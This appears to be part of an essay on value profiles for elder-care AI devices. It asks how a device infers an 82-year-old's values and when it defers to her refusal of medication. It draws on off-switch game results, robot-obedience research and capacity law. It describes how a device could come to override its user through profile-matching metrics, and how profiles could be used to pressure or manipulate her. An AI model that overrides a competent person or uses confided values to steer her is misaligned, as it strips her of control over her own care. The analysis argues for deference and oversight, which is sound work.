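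Her reply limits what the avatar should do on the evening she refuses. The woman is present and has said that she does not want the tablet, so the device does not need to work out what someone with her values would probably say. The profile can help with questions she has not answered, such as whether she would like the device to ask later how she feels.

Some philosophers of care object to making autonomy so central, because care always involves dependence and vulnerability. Misselhorn considers it patronising to dismiss older people's wish for independence. A value profile can partly accommodate both views, because it can also record that a user prefers company and attention to being left alone.

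### From choices to weights

Misselhorn does not say how the device should calculate a profile from the user's choices. One common method is a logistic model, which gives each option a score and converts the score into the probability that a person would choose it.

Suppose that the woman has declined her tablet and the device could ask an hour later how she is feeling, or leave the question until morning. The early check-in interrupts her, which costs one unit of autonomy. It might also reveal a problem sooner, which gains one unit of health. Her profile gives autonomy a weight of 1.2 and health a weight of 0.6. (All these numbers are invented for illustration.)

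Score = (1.2 × −1) + (0.6 × 1) = −0.6

Probability that she wants the check-in = 1 / (1 + e^0.6) ≈ 35%

A score of 0 would give a probability of 50 per cent. At 35 per cent, the device estimates that she would probably rather be left alone.

The user's choices in the training phase are evidence of how she weights autonomy and health. If she turns down a check-in that would reduce her autonomy by one unit and improve her health by one, she probably gives autonomy more weight. Suppose she accepts a check-in in a scenario where she has not moved for hours, so that the same loss of autonomy brings three units of health. Her health weight is then probably between a third of her autonomy weight and the whole of it. The most informative next scenario would offer about two units of health, because the device cannot yet predict her answer to that.

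The example also shows why a ranking of the user's values is not enough. She ranks autonomy above health in both cases, yet she wants only one of the two check-ins. The device also needs a measure of how much health benefit would make up for an interruption.

A few choices can give only a rough estimate, partly because she might answer differently on another day. The table shows how the result changes with the weights.

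| Autonomy weight | Health weight | Score | Probability that she wants the check-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.2 | −1.4 | 20% |
| 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 | 35% |
| 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.2 | 55% |

If the third row describes her correctly, the best guess is that she wants the check-in. The device should consider asking her when plausible weights lead to different actions, as they do here. If every plausible pair of weights led to the same action, a question would bother her without changing what the device does.

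Asking can also annoy the user. Suppose the device gives the third row a one-in-five chance of being right and thinks that otherwise she would prefer no check-in. Asking then has a one-in-five chance of gaining 0.2, an average benefit of 0.04. If the annoyance counts as a loss of 0.5, the question is not worth asking for one evening. But if her answer will apply to the next thirty such evenings, the average benefit is 1.2, and the question is worth asking.

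The device should ask her at a quiet moment on another day whether she would like it to check on her after a refusal, and treat her answer as a standing setting. If it asks an hour after the refusal, the question itself interrupts her.

### Asking, watching and listening

Training scenarios are one source for a profile. A designer could also use a standard questionnaire, observe what the user does, or have a language model analyse her conversations.

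| Source | Burden on the user | Privacy | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Perhaps 20 minutes of abstract questions | She discloses only her answers | She misreads a question, or describes the person she would like to be |
| Choices in scenarios | Tiring, but closer to daily life | She discloses only her choices | She chooses differently when the situation is real |
| Behaviour | Almost none | The device monitors her constantly, and often her visitors too | It infers the wrong motive, or observes an unusual week |
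| Conversation | Little, if she would talk to it anyway | It analyses confidences, including other people's | It takes silence for indifference, or reads too much into a remark |

Most of the recent studies use Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire. It has 57 items, three for each of 19 values. Each item describes a person, and respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much that person is like them. Researchers average the three answers for each value, then subtract the respondent's average over all 57 items to correct for people who give high ratings to everything. If the woman's overall average is 4.5 and she averages 5.5 on independence of action, her score for that value is +1.0.

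A questionnaire about general values cannot show what a user wants a device to do about her medication, because someone who values independence may still welcome a reminder. Scenarios are more useful because they cover the device's actions.

### Inferring motives from behaviour

People often find it hard to explain their motives even when asked, which is one reason Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Latticing*, tried to infer them from computer use. Their software took screenshots over at least four days, and language models turned these into simple observations of what each person did. A model then looked for observations that formed a pattern or seemed to conflict, and suggested a motive that would explain them. It repeated this step on the daily results to find motives that recurred across days.

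Nine participants gave 174 ratings of statements about themselves, on a scale from −3 to +3. Half the statements came from this method and half from an earlier one that mostly reported facts. Participants found the inferred motives more revealing of who they were (an average of 1.17 against −0.37) but somewhat less accurate (1.30 against 1.72). The difference in accuracy was not statistically significant, but with only nine people the study could easily have missed a real one. In a care device, a correct record that the woman refuses evening tablets is more useful than a deep but mistaken explanation of why.

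Zhao and colleagues then asked 12 other people to rate 140 actions that an assistant proposed to take for them. Actions based on inferred motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing people's underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. Both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness.

The software's mistakes are as relevant to care as the averages. It detected that one man's cooking with friends competed with his research, and treated this as a problem. He agreed that the two competed but did not think anything was wrong. A device could similarly detect that the woman skips tablets when friends visit and classify this as self-neglect, when she has decided that the evening matters more. Another participant found that the software had described her as she was during spring break. A device that first observes the woman in the week after a fall may record her as much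 more timid than she usually is.

Misselhorn warns that collecting data on a user's behaviour may itself violate one of the user's values, such as privacy. If the device takes weeks of monitoring to detect that the woman dislikes being monitored, it has already done what she objects to. The designer therefore has to ask for her consent before the device starts collecting data.

### Inferring values from conversation

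Yun and colleagues tested whether a language model could infer values from ordinary talk. Twenty people chatted for about a month with "Day", a chatbot whose instructions told it to behave like a curious friend and did not mention values. Each person sent an average of 159 messages. A language model then used each person's chats to answer the 57-item questionnaire on their behalf, and the researchers compared its answers with the person's own.

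The correlation between the two sets of value scores was about 0.58, where 1 would be perfect agreement in ranking and 0 would be no relation. The model gave exactly the same rating as the person about 30 per cent of the time, and came within one point about 64 per cent of the time. Coming within one point is fairly easy on a six-point scale, because a model that always answered 5 would do so whenever the person chose 4, 5 or 6.

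For independence of thought, the model came within one point of people's answers about 75 per cent of the time, but that figure is misleading because agreement was only 0.01 on a measure that corrects for chance. The participants' own answers to the three questions on this value were also inconsistent, so the questionnaire may partly explain the low agreement. Agreement on independence of action was better, at 0.32. The model tended to overestimate how much people valued independence. A care device with the same tendency would too often leave its user alone when she wanted help.

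Participants also compared a chart of their questionnaire results with a chart of the model's answers, without knowing which was which. Fifteen thought their own results described them better, and five chose the model's. One of the five had misread some of the questions. Another thought that, as a Korean, she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale. These cases show that self-report can be wrong too, so a mismatch between the questionnaire and the model's answers is not always the model's error.

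Some of the model's errors came from what people had not discussed. One man rated his country's security 5 out of 6, but the model gave it 2 because the subject had never come up. It also cited another man's cheap kebab lunch as evidence that he did not care about wealth. The woman might never mention her health to the device because she discusses it with her doctor. The device should record a value as unknown, rather than unimportant, when there is no evidence about it.

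The sample limits how far these results apply to her. The participants were all in their twenties, and the researchers recruited them through their own networks. Misselhorn points out that people weigh capabilities differently at different stages of life, and that young people struggle to anticipate how they will see things in old age. The study gives no direct evidence about how accurately a model would infer an 82-year-old's values.

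Conversation can also make the user less aware that she is supplying data. One participant said that Day had seemed like a person but had been "taking notes" in the background. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (Yun, Taranova and colleagues, 2026) summarises a related study in which 11 of 22 participants felt that Day had an agenda of its own. A lonely user may tell a friendly device things that she would never enter on a form. She should know beforehand that it will analyse her conversations to find out what she values and wants, and she should be able to talk to it without adding to the profile.

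The woman's consent does not cover the other people she talks about. Participants in the chatbot study mentioned their mothers and roommates, and Yun and colleagues warn that a system can build profiles of such people without their agreement. If the woman complains that her daughter is a worrier, the device may use this to understand the woman's wish for privacy, but it should not start a profile of the daughter.

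### Questions that change the answer

Just asking people about their values can change those values. Rahman and colleagues cite earlier work that found this, and a review of 25 experiments in which deliberate interventions had small to medium effects on values. Their own experiment tested whether a conversation could change people's values even when nobody was trying to persuade anyone.

The researchers gave 200 adults in the United States three real dilemmas. For each, participants wrote advice to the person facing it and completed a version of Schwartz's questionnaire. During the second dilemma, some participants talked with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes, while a control group read a fixed text written by AI. The researchers had instructed the models to help people think without recommending a decision, and the instructions named no values.

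People who talked to a model gave personal values more priority over social ones than the control group did. The difference was between 0.31 and 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, a small to medium effect. It came mainly from values such as achievement and power. By the third dilemma, when nobody used a model, the difference had almost disappeared.

The researchers registered their plan in advance and assigned participants to groups at random, so the experiment is good evidence that such conversations can temporarily change what people say they value. It is weaker evidence about the woman, because participants were advising strangers and the main change did not concern independence or health. Still, if a device talks to her about a refused tablet and immediately updates her profile, it may record an effect of the conversation as a lasting value. It would be safer to wait, ask again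 on a different day and change the profile only if her answers agree.

Explaining the profile to the user can also influence her. In the chatbot study, the man whose interest in national security the model had underestimated began to doubt his own answer after he read its reasoning. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement too readily. If the device tells the woman that she doesn't care much about her health and explains why, she may agree only because the explanation is persuasive. The device should ask for her own view first, and then show her the remarks it based its estimate on.

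### Getting a model to follow the profile

An accurate profile is useful only if the device acts on it. In an ethics module, the designer can connect the profile's weights directly to the rules. A language-model assistant also has tendencies from its training, which may lead it to give advice that doesn't fit the profile.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, measured how closely a language model's advice followed profiles from Schwartz's questionnaire. They selected 152 very different profiles from a sample of 959 people in the United States and used them to test the model on invented dilemmas in which values conflict. Another language model rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers compared the order of the values in these ratings with their order in the profile.

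Without any information about the person, the correlation was 0.131. Giving the model the person's age, gender, politics and ethnicity raised it only to 0.133, which is a good reason not to guess the 82-year-old woman's values from her age. Giving the model the full profile raised the correlation to 0.292, and selecting only the values most relevant to the question raised it to 0.372. The best method combined this selection with extra training on pairs of answers, one that expressed a value and one that did not, and reached 0.522.

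The method selects values by multiplying each profile score by the value's relevance to the question, which is rated 0, 0.5 or 1. Suppose the woman scores +1.0 on independence and +0.6 on caring for people close to her. If independence is fully relevant to a question about the tablet and caring is half relevant, the products are 1.0 and 0.3, so the model should emphasise both. Personal safety is also fully relevant, but she scores −0.4 on it, so the model should give it less priority.

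That last instruction could be dangerous in a care device. The scores are relative to her own average, so she may still care about safety despite scoring −0.4 on it. If she averages 5.4 across the questionnaire and gives safety a 5, her score is −0.4 even though she has said that caring about safety is like her. A designer should keep the original ratings alongside the relative scores, and should not let a low score remove a safety warning.

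The model's advice most closely matched the profiles of people who put care for others, tolerance or security first. The match was weaker for people who valued independence and new experiences, and weakest for those who cared most about power, status or achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that, by default, models' advice is cautious and considerate of others, which makes other priorities harder to express. If so, an assistant may serve a user who wants to be safe better than one who wants to be left alone, even when both profiles are correct.

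The main tests used a small model with 8 billion parameters. The gap may differ in today's much larger models, although a version of Gemini showed the same pattern. Human readers also noticed less of a difference than the correlations suggest. With the selection method and no extra training, they rated the intended values only 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale than in ordinary answers.

A device that can match its advice to a person's values can also use those values to persuade her. Poole and Jahanbakhsh acknowledge that the method always carries this risk, and call for safeguards such as telling users when a system has tailored its answers to them. They also say responsible use requires informed consent that the user can withdraw. Yun and colleagues use the term "weaponized empathy" for systems that sound caring and understanding but aim to steer people or extract information from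 them. In their survey, 17 of the 20 participants worried about companies building value profiles.

For example, the woman's profile might show that she dreads being a burden. The device could then tell her that if she has a stroke, her daughter will have to give up work to look after her. This might be true and might get her to take the tablet, but the device would be using what she had confided to pressure her. A designer can reduce the risk by letting the profile influence when and how often the device speaks, but having the device give every user the same plain account of what a missed dose may do. The company should also keep the profile away from its marketing department, and delete it and anything inferred from it if she withdraws consent.

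## Deciding what happens when the value profile and the user disagree

Even a good value profile will sometimes favour one action while the user asks for another. Suppose the 82-year-old woman put health first in the training scenarios and has taken her tablet on all but a few evenings this year, but tonight she declines it. The device can defer to her, leaving the decision in her hands even though its own estimate favours taking the tablet, or it can override her because of the profile.

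### How a profile comes to overrule its user

A designer can arrive at a device that overrides its user through steps that each look reasonable. The designer creates the value profile so that the device can act when the user has given no instruction. Engineers then test the device by counting how often its actions match the profile, so matching the profile becomes the goal. An instruction that departs from the profile then looks like an error the user made because she was tired or misunderstood the question. Finally, the designer lets the device correct the error for her own good. The device now follows the profile instead of the user, and it treats her refusal only as another sign that she is tired or confused.

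In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin warned that people who claim to know what someone's "real" self wants can ignore what she says and coerce her in that self's name. A device that overrides its user because of her value profile relies on the same claim. The profile expresses the claim in numbers, which makes it more persuasive but no better founded.

The value profile and the user can disagree for several reasons. The profile may be wrong or incomplete. The user may have changed her mind about what matters to her, or be knowingly acting out of character. Illness may also have taken away her ability to make this decision. The device has the same data in each case, a prediction that she would say yes and her actual answer of no. But unless she has lost capacity, the decision is hers, so the device can accept her answer and find out later whether the profile needs changing.

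### Two rules for correction

Misselhorn describes the user's power to correct a moral avatar in two ways. When she explains how the device learns, she says the user must be able to reverse its decisions at any point "if they are not in accordance with the user's value profile". She omits this condition when she defends the avatar against the charge that it weakens moral autonomy, saying only that the user must be able to correct it at any time.

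The two rules agree when the device misapplies the profile, but they differ when it applies the profile correctly and the woman still objects. Read literally, the conditional rule then gives her no grounds for correction, because the profile recommends pressing her to take the tablet. Somebody would also have to judge whether the decision fits the profile, and the obvious choice is the device that calculated it. If she said "that isn't what I want", the device would show her a list of her own earlier answers.

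Misselhorn probably doesn't intend this. Her reason for the unconditional rule is that even a system that tries to adapt to its user can get the user's values wrong. If "value profile" in the first passage means the values the user actually holds, not the device's model of them, the condition only describes why the user might want to correct the device. A programmer still has to choose one rule, and the unconditional one fits Misselhorn's purpose better because she wants the avatar to decide only where the user cannot.

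### What deferring is worth

A device might have reason to defer to its user even if its only goal were to do what is best for them. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple game in which a robot can take an action whose value to a human is U. The robot is uncertain about U and assigns a probability to each value it might take. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

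A rational human, meaning here one who always picks what is better for her, allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative. Waiting for her decision is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0. Acting at once is worth E[U], the plain average, and stopping is worth 0. Replacing negative values with 0 cannot lower the average or leave it below 0, so deferring to a rational human is never worse than acting or stopping. It is strictly better than both when the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

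Suppose the device is considering whether to keep urging the tablet on the woman this evening. It gives a probability of 0.7 that this would serve her well, worth +10, and 0.3 that it would be an intrusion worth −20. (The numbers are invented.)

Acting = (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × −20) = 1

Deferring to a rational user = (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7

Real users make mistakes. Let e be the probability that she chooses wrongly, either stopping a good action or allowing a bad one.

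Deferring = 0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e

This is greater than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 46 per cent. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would err 50 per cent of the time, so with this much uncertainty the device should defer to almost anyone who chooses better than chance.

Now suppose the device is certain that urging her is worth +10. Acting is then worth 10 and deferring is worth 10 − 10e, so by the device's calculation, deferring to a perfect user gains nothing and deferring to anyone else loses value. If the certainty is mistaken and the odds are still 0.7 to 0.3, acting yields 1 on average. Deferring to a user who errs one time in ten would have yielded 5.7, but the device cannot detect this difference from its own calculation.

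The table shows what happens between these two cases.

| Device's confidence that urging her is good | Acting | Deferring | Deferring wins while her error rate is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 − 13e | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 − 10.5e | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10e | No rate |

If a woman errs one time in ten, the device leaves the decision to her when it is 90 per cent confident but overrides her at 95 per cent, although she has not changed. The calculation therefore shifts towards overriding her as the profile improves, or merely collects enough data to look precise. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reports that a robot has less incentive to let a human switch it off when it is too certain of what she wants and takes her to be irrational.

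Designers can't fix this by making the device doubt everything, because a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes useless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss of usefulness grows as the robot has more actions to choose from. They recommend representing the real uncertainty as accurately as possible.

They also accept that some people should not have the switch. Their example is a toddler riding to preschool in a driverless car, where a big red off switch would be irresponsible. They say the same argument would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. This distinction matters for designers of home care devices because people easily mistake frailty for confusion.

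The model is seriously limited because it treats the woman's refusal only as evidence about what is good for her. If she errs often enough, the device may overrule her. But a competent adult has the right to refuse even if she is a poor judge of risk. A designer could subtract a penalty for ignoring her refusal, but if the penalty were small compared with the stakes, the device would still overrule her once it calculated a high enough probability that she was wrong. It would be safer to use the calculation to decide what the device proposes, but not whether her refusal stands.

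Even under the model's assumptions, a device that knew the woman's values perfectly could be wrong to overrule her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the human may know a crucial fact that the robot doesn't. She may have taken the tablet at lunch, or her doctor may have rung that afternoon to tell her to stop taking it.

### When the profile leaves something out

The off-switch game takes the robot's uncertainty as given. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that uses a person's orders to learn what she wants. They proved that if the person sometimes gives the wrong order, the best such robot does at least as well as one that always obeys, and eventually better. It gains this advantage only by disobeying some orders, and in the long run it follows only the right ones.

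The proof assumes that the robot has the right model of the person, so the researchers also simulated robots with wrong ones. In the simulations, people's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots that also tracked irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Robots that lacked some of the real features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

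For example, suppose the woman's tablet makes her get up twice in the night, and she cares about her sleep, but her profile has no entry for sleep. The only relevant entry is health, which always counts in favour of the tablet, so no ranking in the profile could make her refusal sensible. Milli and colleagues show that a robot in this position will not follow such an order even the first time, because its model allows no explanation for the refusal except a mistake.

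A designer can reduce the danger by giving the profile more entries than seem necessary. Maximum likelihood estimation can also help. It picks the preferences that make the person's orders most probable, without starting from expectations about what she is like. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot using this method follows a person's first order whenever any other robot that acts on inferred preferences would. Under their assumptions, its actions also stay the same if it has misjudged how often she errs. An estimate that starts from what most 82-year-olds want has neither guarantee.

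The researchers also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys every order during a trial period. After each order, it works out which preferences would best explain that order alone, then checks whether those preferences would have led it to the action ordered. If they often would not, the model is probably missing a feature, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, the test improved the performance of robots with missing features and did not harm that of robots with complete models. A care device could run the same check on the woman's refusals. If the check failed repeatedly, the device should ask her whether there is something about the evening tablet it doesn't know.

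Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should lean towards obedience until their models are good enough. That is sensible for a robot that makes coffee, but the woman would keep authority over her own medicine however good the device's model became. The results also come from proofs and simulations in which people err at random, whereas real people put things off, forget, or avoid what frightens them. Milli and colleagues themselves say that humans do not truly fit their model.

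### Soft and hard paternalism

A designer might still think that some refusals are so unwise that the device should resist them. In *Harm to Self* (1986), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. Soft paternalism permits interference only when a choice is not voluntary enough to be the person's own, for instance because she is misinformed or confused, or while someone finds out whether it is. Hard paternalism also permits interference with informed, voluntary choices.

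John Stuart Mill gave the standard example in *On Liberty* (1859). A man is about to step onto a bridge known to be unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Anyone may seize him and turn him back, because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thought people should warn him but leave the choice to him, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think.

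The device can apply soft paternalism without overriding anyone. Suppose the pharmacist has replaced two of the woman's tablets with a single combined one, so that skipping it means missing both drugs. She may not know this, and the device should tell her. If she answers that she knows and still doesn't want the tablet, soft paternalism offers no further reason to interfere.

*Against Autonomy* (Sarah Conly, 2013) makes a serious argument for hard paternalism: people predictably choose poor means to their own ends, so preventing some choices helps them get what they want. Missed medicine is a plausible example. However, Conly mainly defends laws, such as a ban on cigarettes, that legislators debate in public and that apply to everyone. A device in a woman's living room would apply a private rule to her alone. It could also seldom show that she had misjudged the means rather than preferred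 a different end, such as a good night's sleep.

Soft paternalism also has a weakness. Nobody decides with complete information and perfect calm, so a designer who demands full voluntariness can justify any interference and still call it soft. Feinberg thought the standard of voluntariness should rise with the danger and permanence of the harm. On this view, a device could be justified in asking the user an extra question about a blood clot drug that it would not ask about a vitamin, but not in ignoring her answer.

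### The better-informed self

A profile might also have authority because it represents what the woman would want if she were thinking clearly. In his 1986 article *Moral Realism*, Peter Railton proposed that what is good for a person is what a fully informed and rational version of herself would want her to want. This explains why getting what she asks for can be bad for her, as when she asks for a drink without knowing that it contains poison.

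This standard is hard to apply in a device because nobody can consult the idealised woman, so the designer has to decide what she would know. She would presumably know the statistics on strokes, but also how it feels to lie awake at 82. If the device collected its scenarios on quiet mornings, the profile reflects what the actual woman values at those times, and it is not obvious that this should override what she wants in the evening.

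This idea is useful in that the device can often test it. If the device estimates that the user would choose differently knowing a certain fact, it can tell her the fact and see whether she changes her mind. If she doesn't, her actual preference has stayed the same under the only idealisation the device could carry out.

### Earlier wishes and present ones

People also disagree with their earlier selves, which philosophers have debated mostly in connection with dementia. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy to a medical student who visited her. He imagines that Margo, while still competent, had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness. He argues that doctors should respect it because it expresses her considered view of her life as a whole, and she can no longer form such a view. Rebecca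 Dresser objected that people cannot foresee what life with dementia will be like, and that doctors owe their care to the patient as she is now. Agnieszka Jaworska added in 1999 that many people with dementia can still value things when they can no longer plan how to get them.

Dworkin and Dresser are arguing about someone who has lost the capacity to decide, but the woman of 82 still has it. If she wrote last year that she wanted every tablet and now declines one, she has changed her mind or made an exception, and neither writer gives a reason to hold her to the earlier statement.

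Some people arrange in advance for others to override their later wishes. Odysseus had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore his pleas when he heard the Sirens. Psychiatrists call an advance instruction a "Ulysses contract" when a patient, often someone with bipolar disorder, asks to be treated during a future episode even if she refuses treatment then. Dutch mental health law provides for such instructions.

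Suppose the woman told her device in April, "If I say no in the evening, don't give up. I'm only tired." Ignoring this instruction would also fail to respect her. The device can follow it by reminding her once that she asked it to press her. If she says no again, it should stop, and ask on another day whether she still wants the instruction. Tiredness does not normally remove a person's capacity, so her decision in April has no more authority than her decision tonight. The instruction can determine how often the device asks, but it cannot override a competent refusal. If she wants an instruction that binds her when she cannot decide, she should make it with a clinician, who can record what would trigger it and who would confirm that she had lost capacity.

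A value profile has less authority than any of these instructions because the device inferred it and the woman never issued it. A high weight on health in the profile does not mean that she has promised to take her tablets.

### Predicting what a patient would choose

Medical ethicists have debated a similar kind of prediction. When a patient cannot decide, doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. A 2006 review by Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that these surrogates correctly predicted patients' answers to hypothetical cases only about 68 per cent of the time. Annette Rid and David Wendler (2014) therefore proposed a patient preference predictor, which would estimate a patient's wishes from surveys of similar people. Brian Earp and colleagues (2024) proposed a personalised version, a language model trained on material the patient had produced while competent.

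Critics of the first version objected that it would treat a patient as a typical member of a group, for reasons that might not be hers. The personalised version partly addresses this objection because it uses her own words. But it may still predict her choice without capturing her reasons, and she may never have wanted a computer involved. Her family might also accept its prediction too readily. Its defenders can reply that relatives guess too, and that people could consent to its use in advance.

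These objections have force even when the patient is unconscious and nobody can ask her, but the woman in her living room has already answered. Suppose a predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about what she would say if asked. It predicts that she will agree to take the tablet, and she says no. The prediction was about her answer, so this is one of the 1 per cent of cases it gets wrong, and its high accuracy is no reason to prefer the prediction to what she said.

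Anyone who still wants to follow the predictor must claim that it estimates something else, such as what she would say at her best. That claim needs its own evidence, because the 99 per cent figure is for agreement with ordinary answers. So the debate supports a modest role for the value profile. If she becomes unable to decide, it can help the person who decides for her, provided that it covers the question. A profile based on choices about reminders gives very little evidence of whether she would want an operation.

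### Capacity and unwise decisions

The law in England and Wales treats refusals similarly. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, people must presume that an adult has capacity unless someone establishes that she lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before treating her as unable to. Neither an unwise decision nor her age or appearance is enough by itself to establish that she lacks capacity.

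A person lacks capacity for a decision if, because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, she cannot do at least one of the following:

- understand the relevant information
- retain it
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision.

She needs to retain the information only long enough to make this decision, so her refusal tonight can still be valid even if she forgets the conversation by morning.

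Under the Act's code of practice, a decision that is obviously irrational or out of character may be a reason to look further into someone's capacity. A value profile could help to show that a decision is out of character, which would give someone a reason to investigate. They might find only that the tablet was keeping the woman awake.

If she does lack capacity, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests. They must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, the beliefs and values that would be likely to influence her, and whether she is likely to regain capacity. Her refusal still carries weight. In *Wye Valley NHS Trust v B* (2015), a hospital asked the Court of Protection for permission to amputate the infected foot of a 73-year-old man with a severe mental illness. The judge, who visited the man, found that he lacked capacity but gave great weight to his steady opposition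 and refused permission.

The Act also gives legal force to an advance decision to refuse treatment. It applies only once the person has lost capacity to make that decision, and she can withdraw it while she still has capacity. She has no matching power to demand treatment in advance, so an earlier request to receive every tablet would count as evidence of her wishes but would not bind anyone.

Article 12 of the United Nations Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others, and requires states to provide the support they need to exercise it. In a 2014 general comment, the committee that monitors the convention said that states should replace substitute decision-making with supported decision-making. Where nobody can determine what a person wants even after significant efforts, the committee says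 decisions should rest on the "best interpretation" of the person's will and preferences, rather than on a judgement of their best interests. Many governments and lawyers dispute this reading, and the Mental Capacity Act does not follow it.

A designer does not have to settle that dispute. Under either approach, the first response to doubt about the user's capacity is to help her decide, and her own values still matter if that help fails. The two approaches differ on what may happen after that, which people should decide rather than the device.

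### When the user comes to agree with the device

A device that never overrides its user can still end up making her decisions if she gradually adopts its advice as her own judgement. *Ethical Issues with Artificial Ethics Assistants* (OʼNeill, Klincewicz and Kemmer, 2022) considers systems that help a person to reason and act by her own values. It argues that no such system can be fully personal, because other people choose what the system asks and the order in which it presents options, and the user cannot reconstruct all those choices. Using the system might also shift her values unintentionally, or keep her from outgrowing the ones she has. A device that keeps quoting her value profile back to her could easily have the second effect.

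In their running example, Flora is thinking of giving up meat, and her grandmother has lovingly cooked her a chicken. She asks her assistant what to do and eats the chicken because it tells her to. They argue that if Flora has not noticed what the meal means to her grandmother, her action may lack moral worth, and she will be no better at handling the next such meal. The claim about moral worth depends on the disputed view that acting morally requires understanding the reasons for the action. The claim about future meals is easier to accept. Likewise, if the woman takes her tablet only because the device recommends it, she will be less able to judge for herself when a doctor offers her a different drug.

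O'Neill and colleagues think that help in advance is less likely to weaken a person's skills than advice given while she is deciding. This is a reason to talk with her on a quiet morning about what the tablet does, rather than have it make a recommendation at eight in the evening.

Evidence about real use is recent. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could lead a person to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that were not authentically hers, or act in ways that did not fit her values. They call this disempowerment *potential* because a transcript rarely shows what the person values or what she did next.

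| What the researchers looked for | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality | 0.076% |
| Severe potential to distort value judgements | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Severe potential to distort actions | between 0.01% and 0.1% |
| Signs that a user had adopted distorted beliefs | 0.048% |
| Signs that a user had taken actions at odds with her values | 0.018% |
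| Moderate or severe potential, in relationships and lifestyle | about 8% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in healthcare and wellness | about 5% |
| Moderate or severe potential, in software development | below 1% |

Serious cases were rare, but moderate ones were much more common in the personal matters a home assistant deals with. In conversations about values, people typically asked for a verdict on themselves or someone close to them, received a definite one, and seldom pushed back. The researchers report that some users sent relatives or partners messages the assistant had written for them and regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me".

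Sharma and colleagues found no conversation in which a distorted value judgement had clearly taken hold. They warn against taking this as reassurance, because their method could detect one only if the user recognised it and said so in the same conversation. Language models classified the conversations and usually came within one severity level of human raters, but the figures are not precise. The data also cover only one company's assistant, several of the researchers work for that company, and the study does not report on older people receiving care. Designers therefore can't use the rates to estimate how often a care device would affect its user in this way, although the rates do show that it happens in ordinary use.

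Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to conversations in general. Ratings fell below average only when there were signs that the user had already acted or judged against their own values. A company that tunes a care device to please its users could therefore make disempowerment worse without seeing the problem in its satisfaction scores.

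Agreement between the user and the profile does not prove that the profile is accurate. Suppose a user corrected the device ten times in its first month and never in its twelfth. The profile may have become accurate, or she may have stopped forming her own views. The designer could check by having the device sometimes ask what she wants without recommending anything. If her answers then differ from the profile, her earlier agreement was partly a result of the device's recommendations.

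Resolving a disagreement between the value profile and the user is harder when the user's memory or attention is failing. London and colleagues warn against conditioning users to change their behaviour to suit the system. They argue that an assistant with such close access to someone's life should act as her fiduciary, meaning that it must serve only her interests. This would rule out advice that serves the manufacturer, but the assistant can still have too much influence over her.

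### A decision procedure

These arguments lead to the following procedure for a refusal that conflicts with the profile.

1. The device makes sure it has heard correctly, and asks once if it is unsure.
2. It tells her, once and plainly, any important fact that she may not know, and reminds her of any instruction she gave for this situation.
3. It checks for a specific sign that she cannot make this decision now. Her age, the refusal itself and the distance from her profile are not enough.
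4. If it finds no such sign, it defers. It leaves the profile unchanged that evening and asks her on another day whether something needs correcting.
5. If it finds one, it helps her to decide, by waiting, using simpler words or trying again at a better time. The prescriber's estimate of how soon a missed dose matters limits how long it can wait. If she can then decide, it defers.
6. If the doubt remains and the decision cannot wait, it passes the question to a person who can assess her capacity. In the meantime it does not force, trick or threaten her into taking the tablet.
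7. If that person finds that she lacks capacity, a person decides for her, and may use the profile as one piece of evidence about her values.

The profile never determines whether a refusal stands. It can help identify which fact she might want to hear in step 2 and inform a human decision in step 7.

In the first case, her capacity is intact that evening, and she says clearly that she doesn't want the tablet. If one missed dose carries little risk, the device stops. If the tablet prevents blood clots, the device gives its one warning and stops when she says she knows, even if its profile gives a 99 per cent probability that she would "really" want the tablet. On Saturday morning it asks whether the evening tablet suits her. She tells it about the broken nights, and it adds sleep to her profile and suggests asking her doctor about taking the tablet at a different time.

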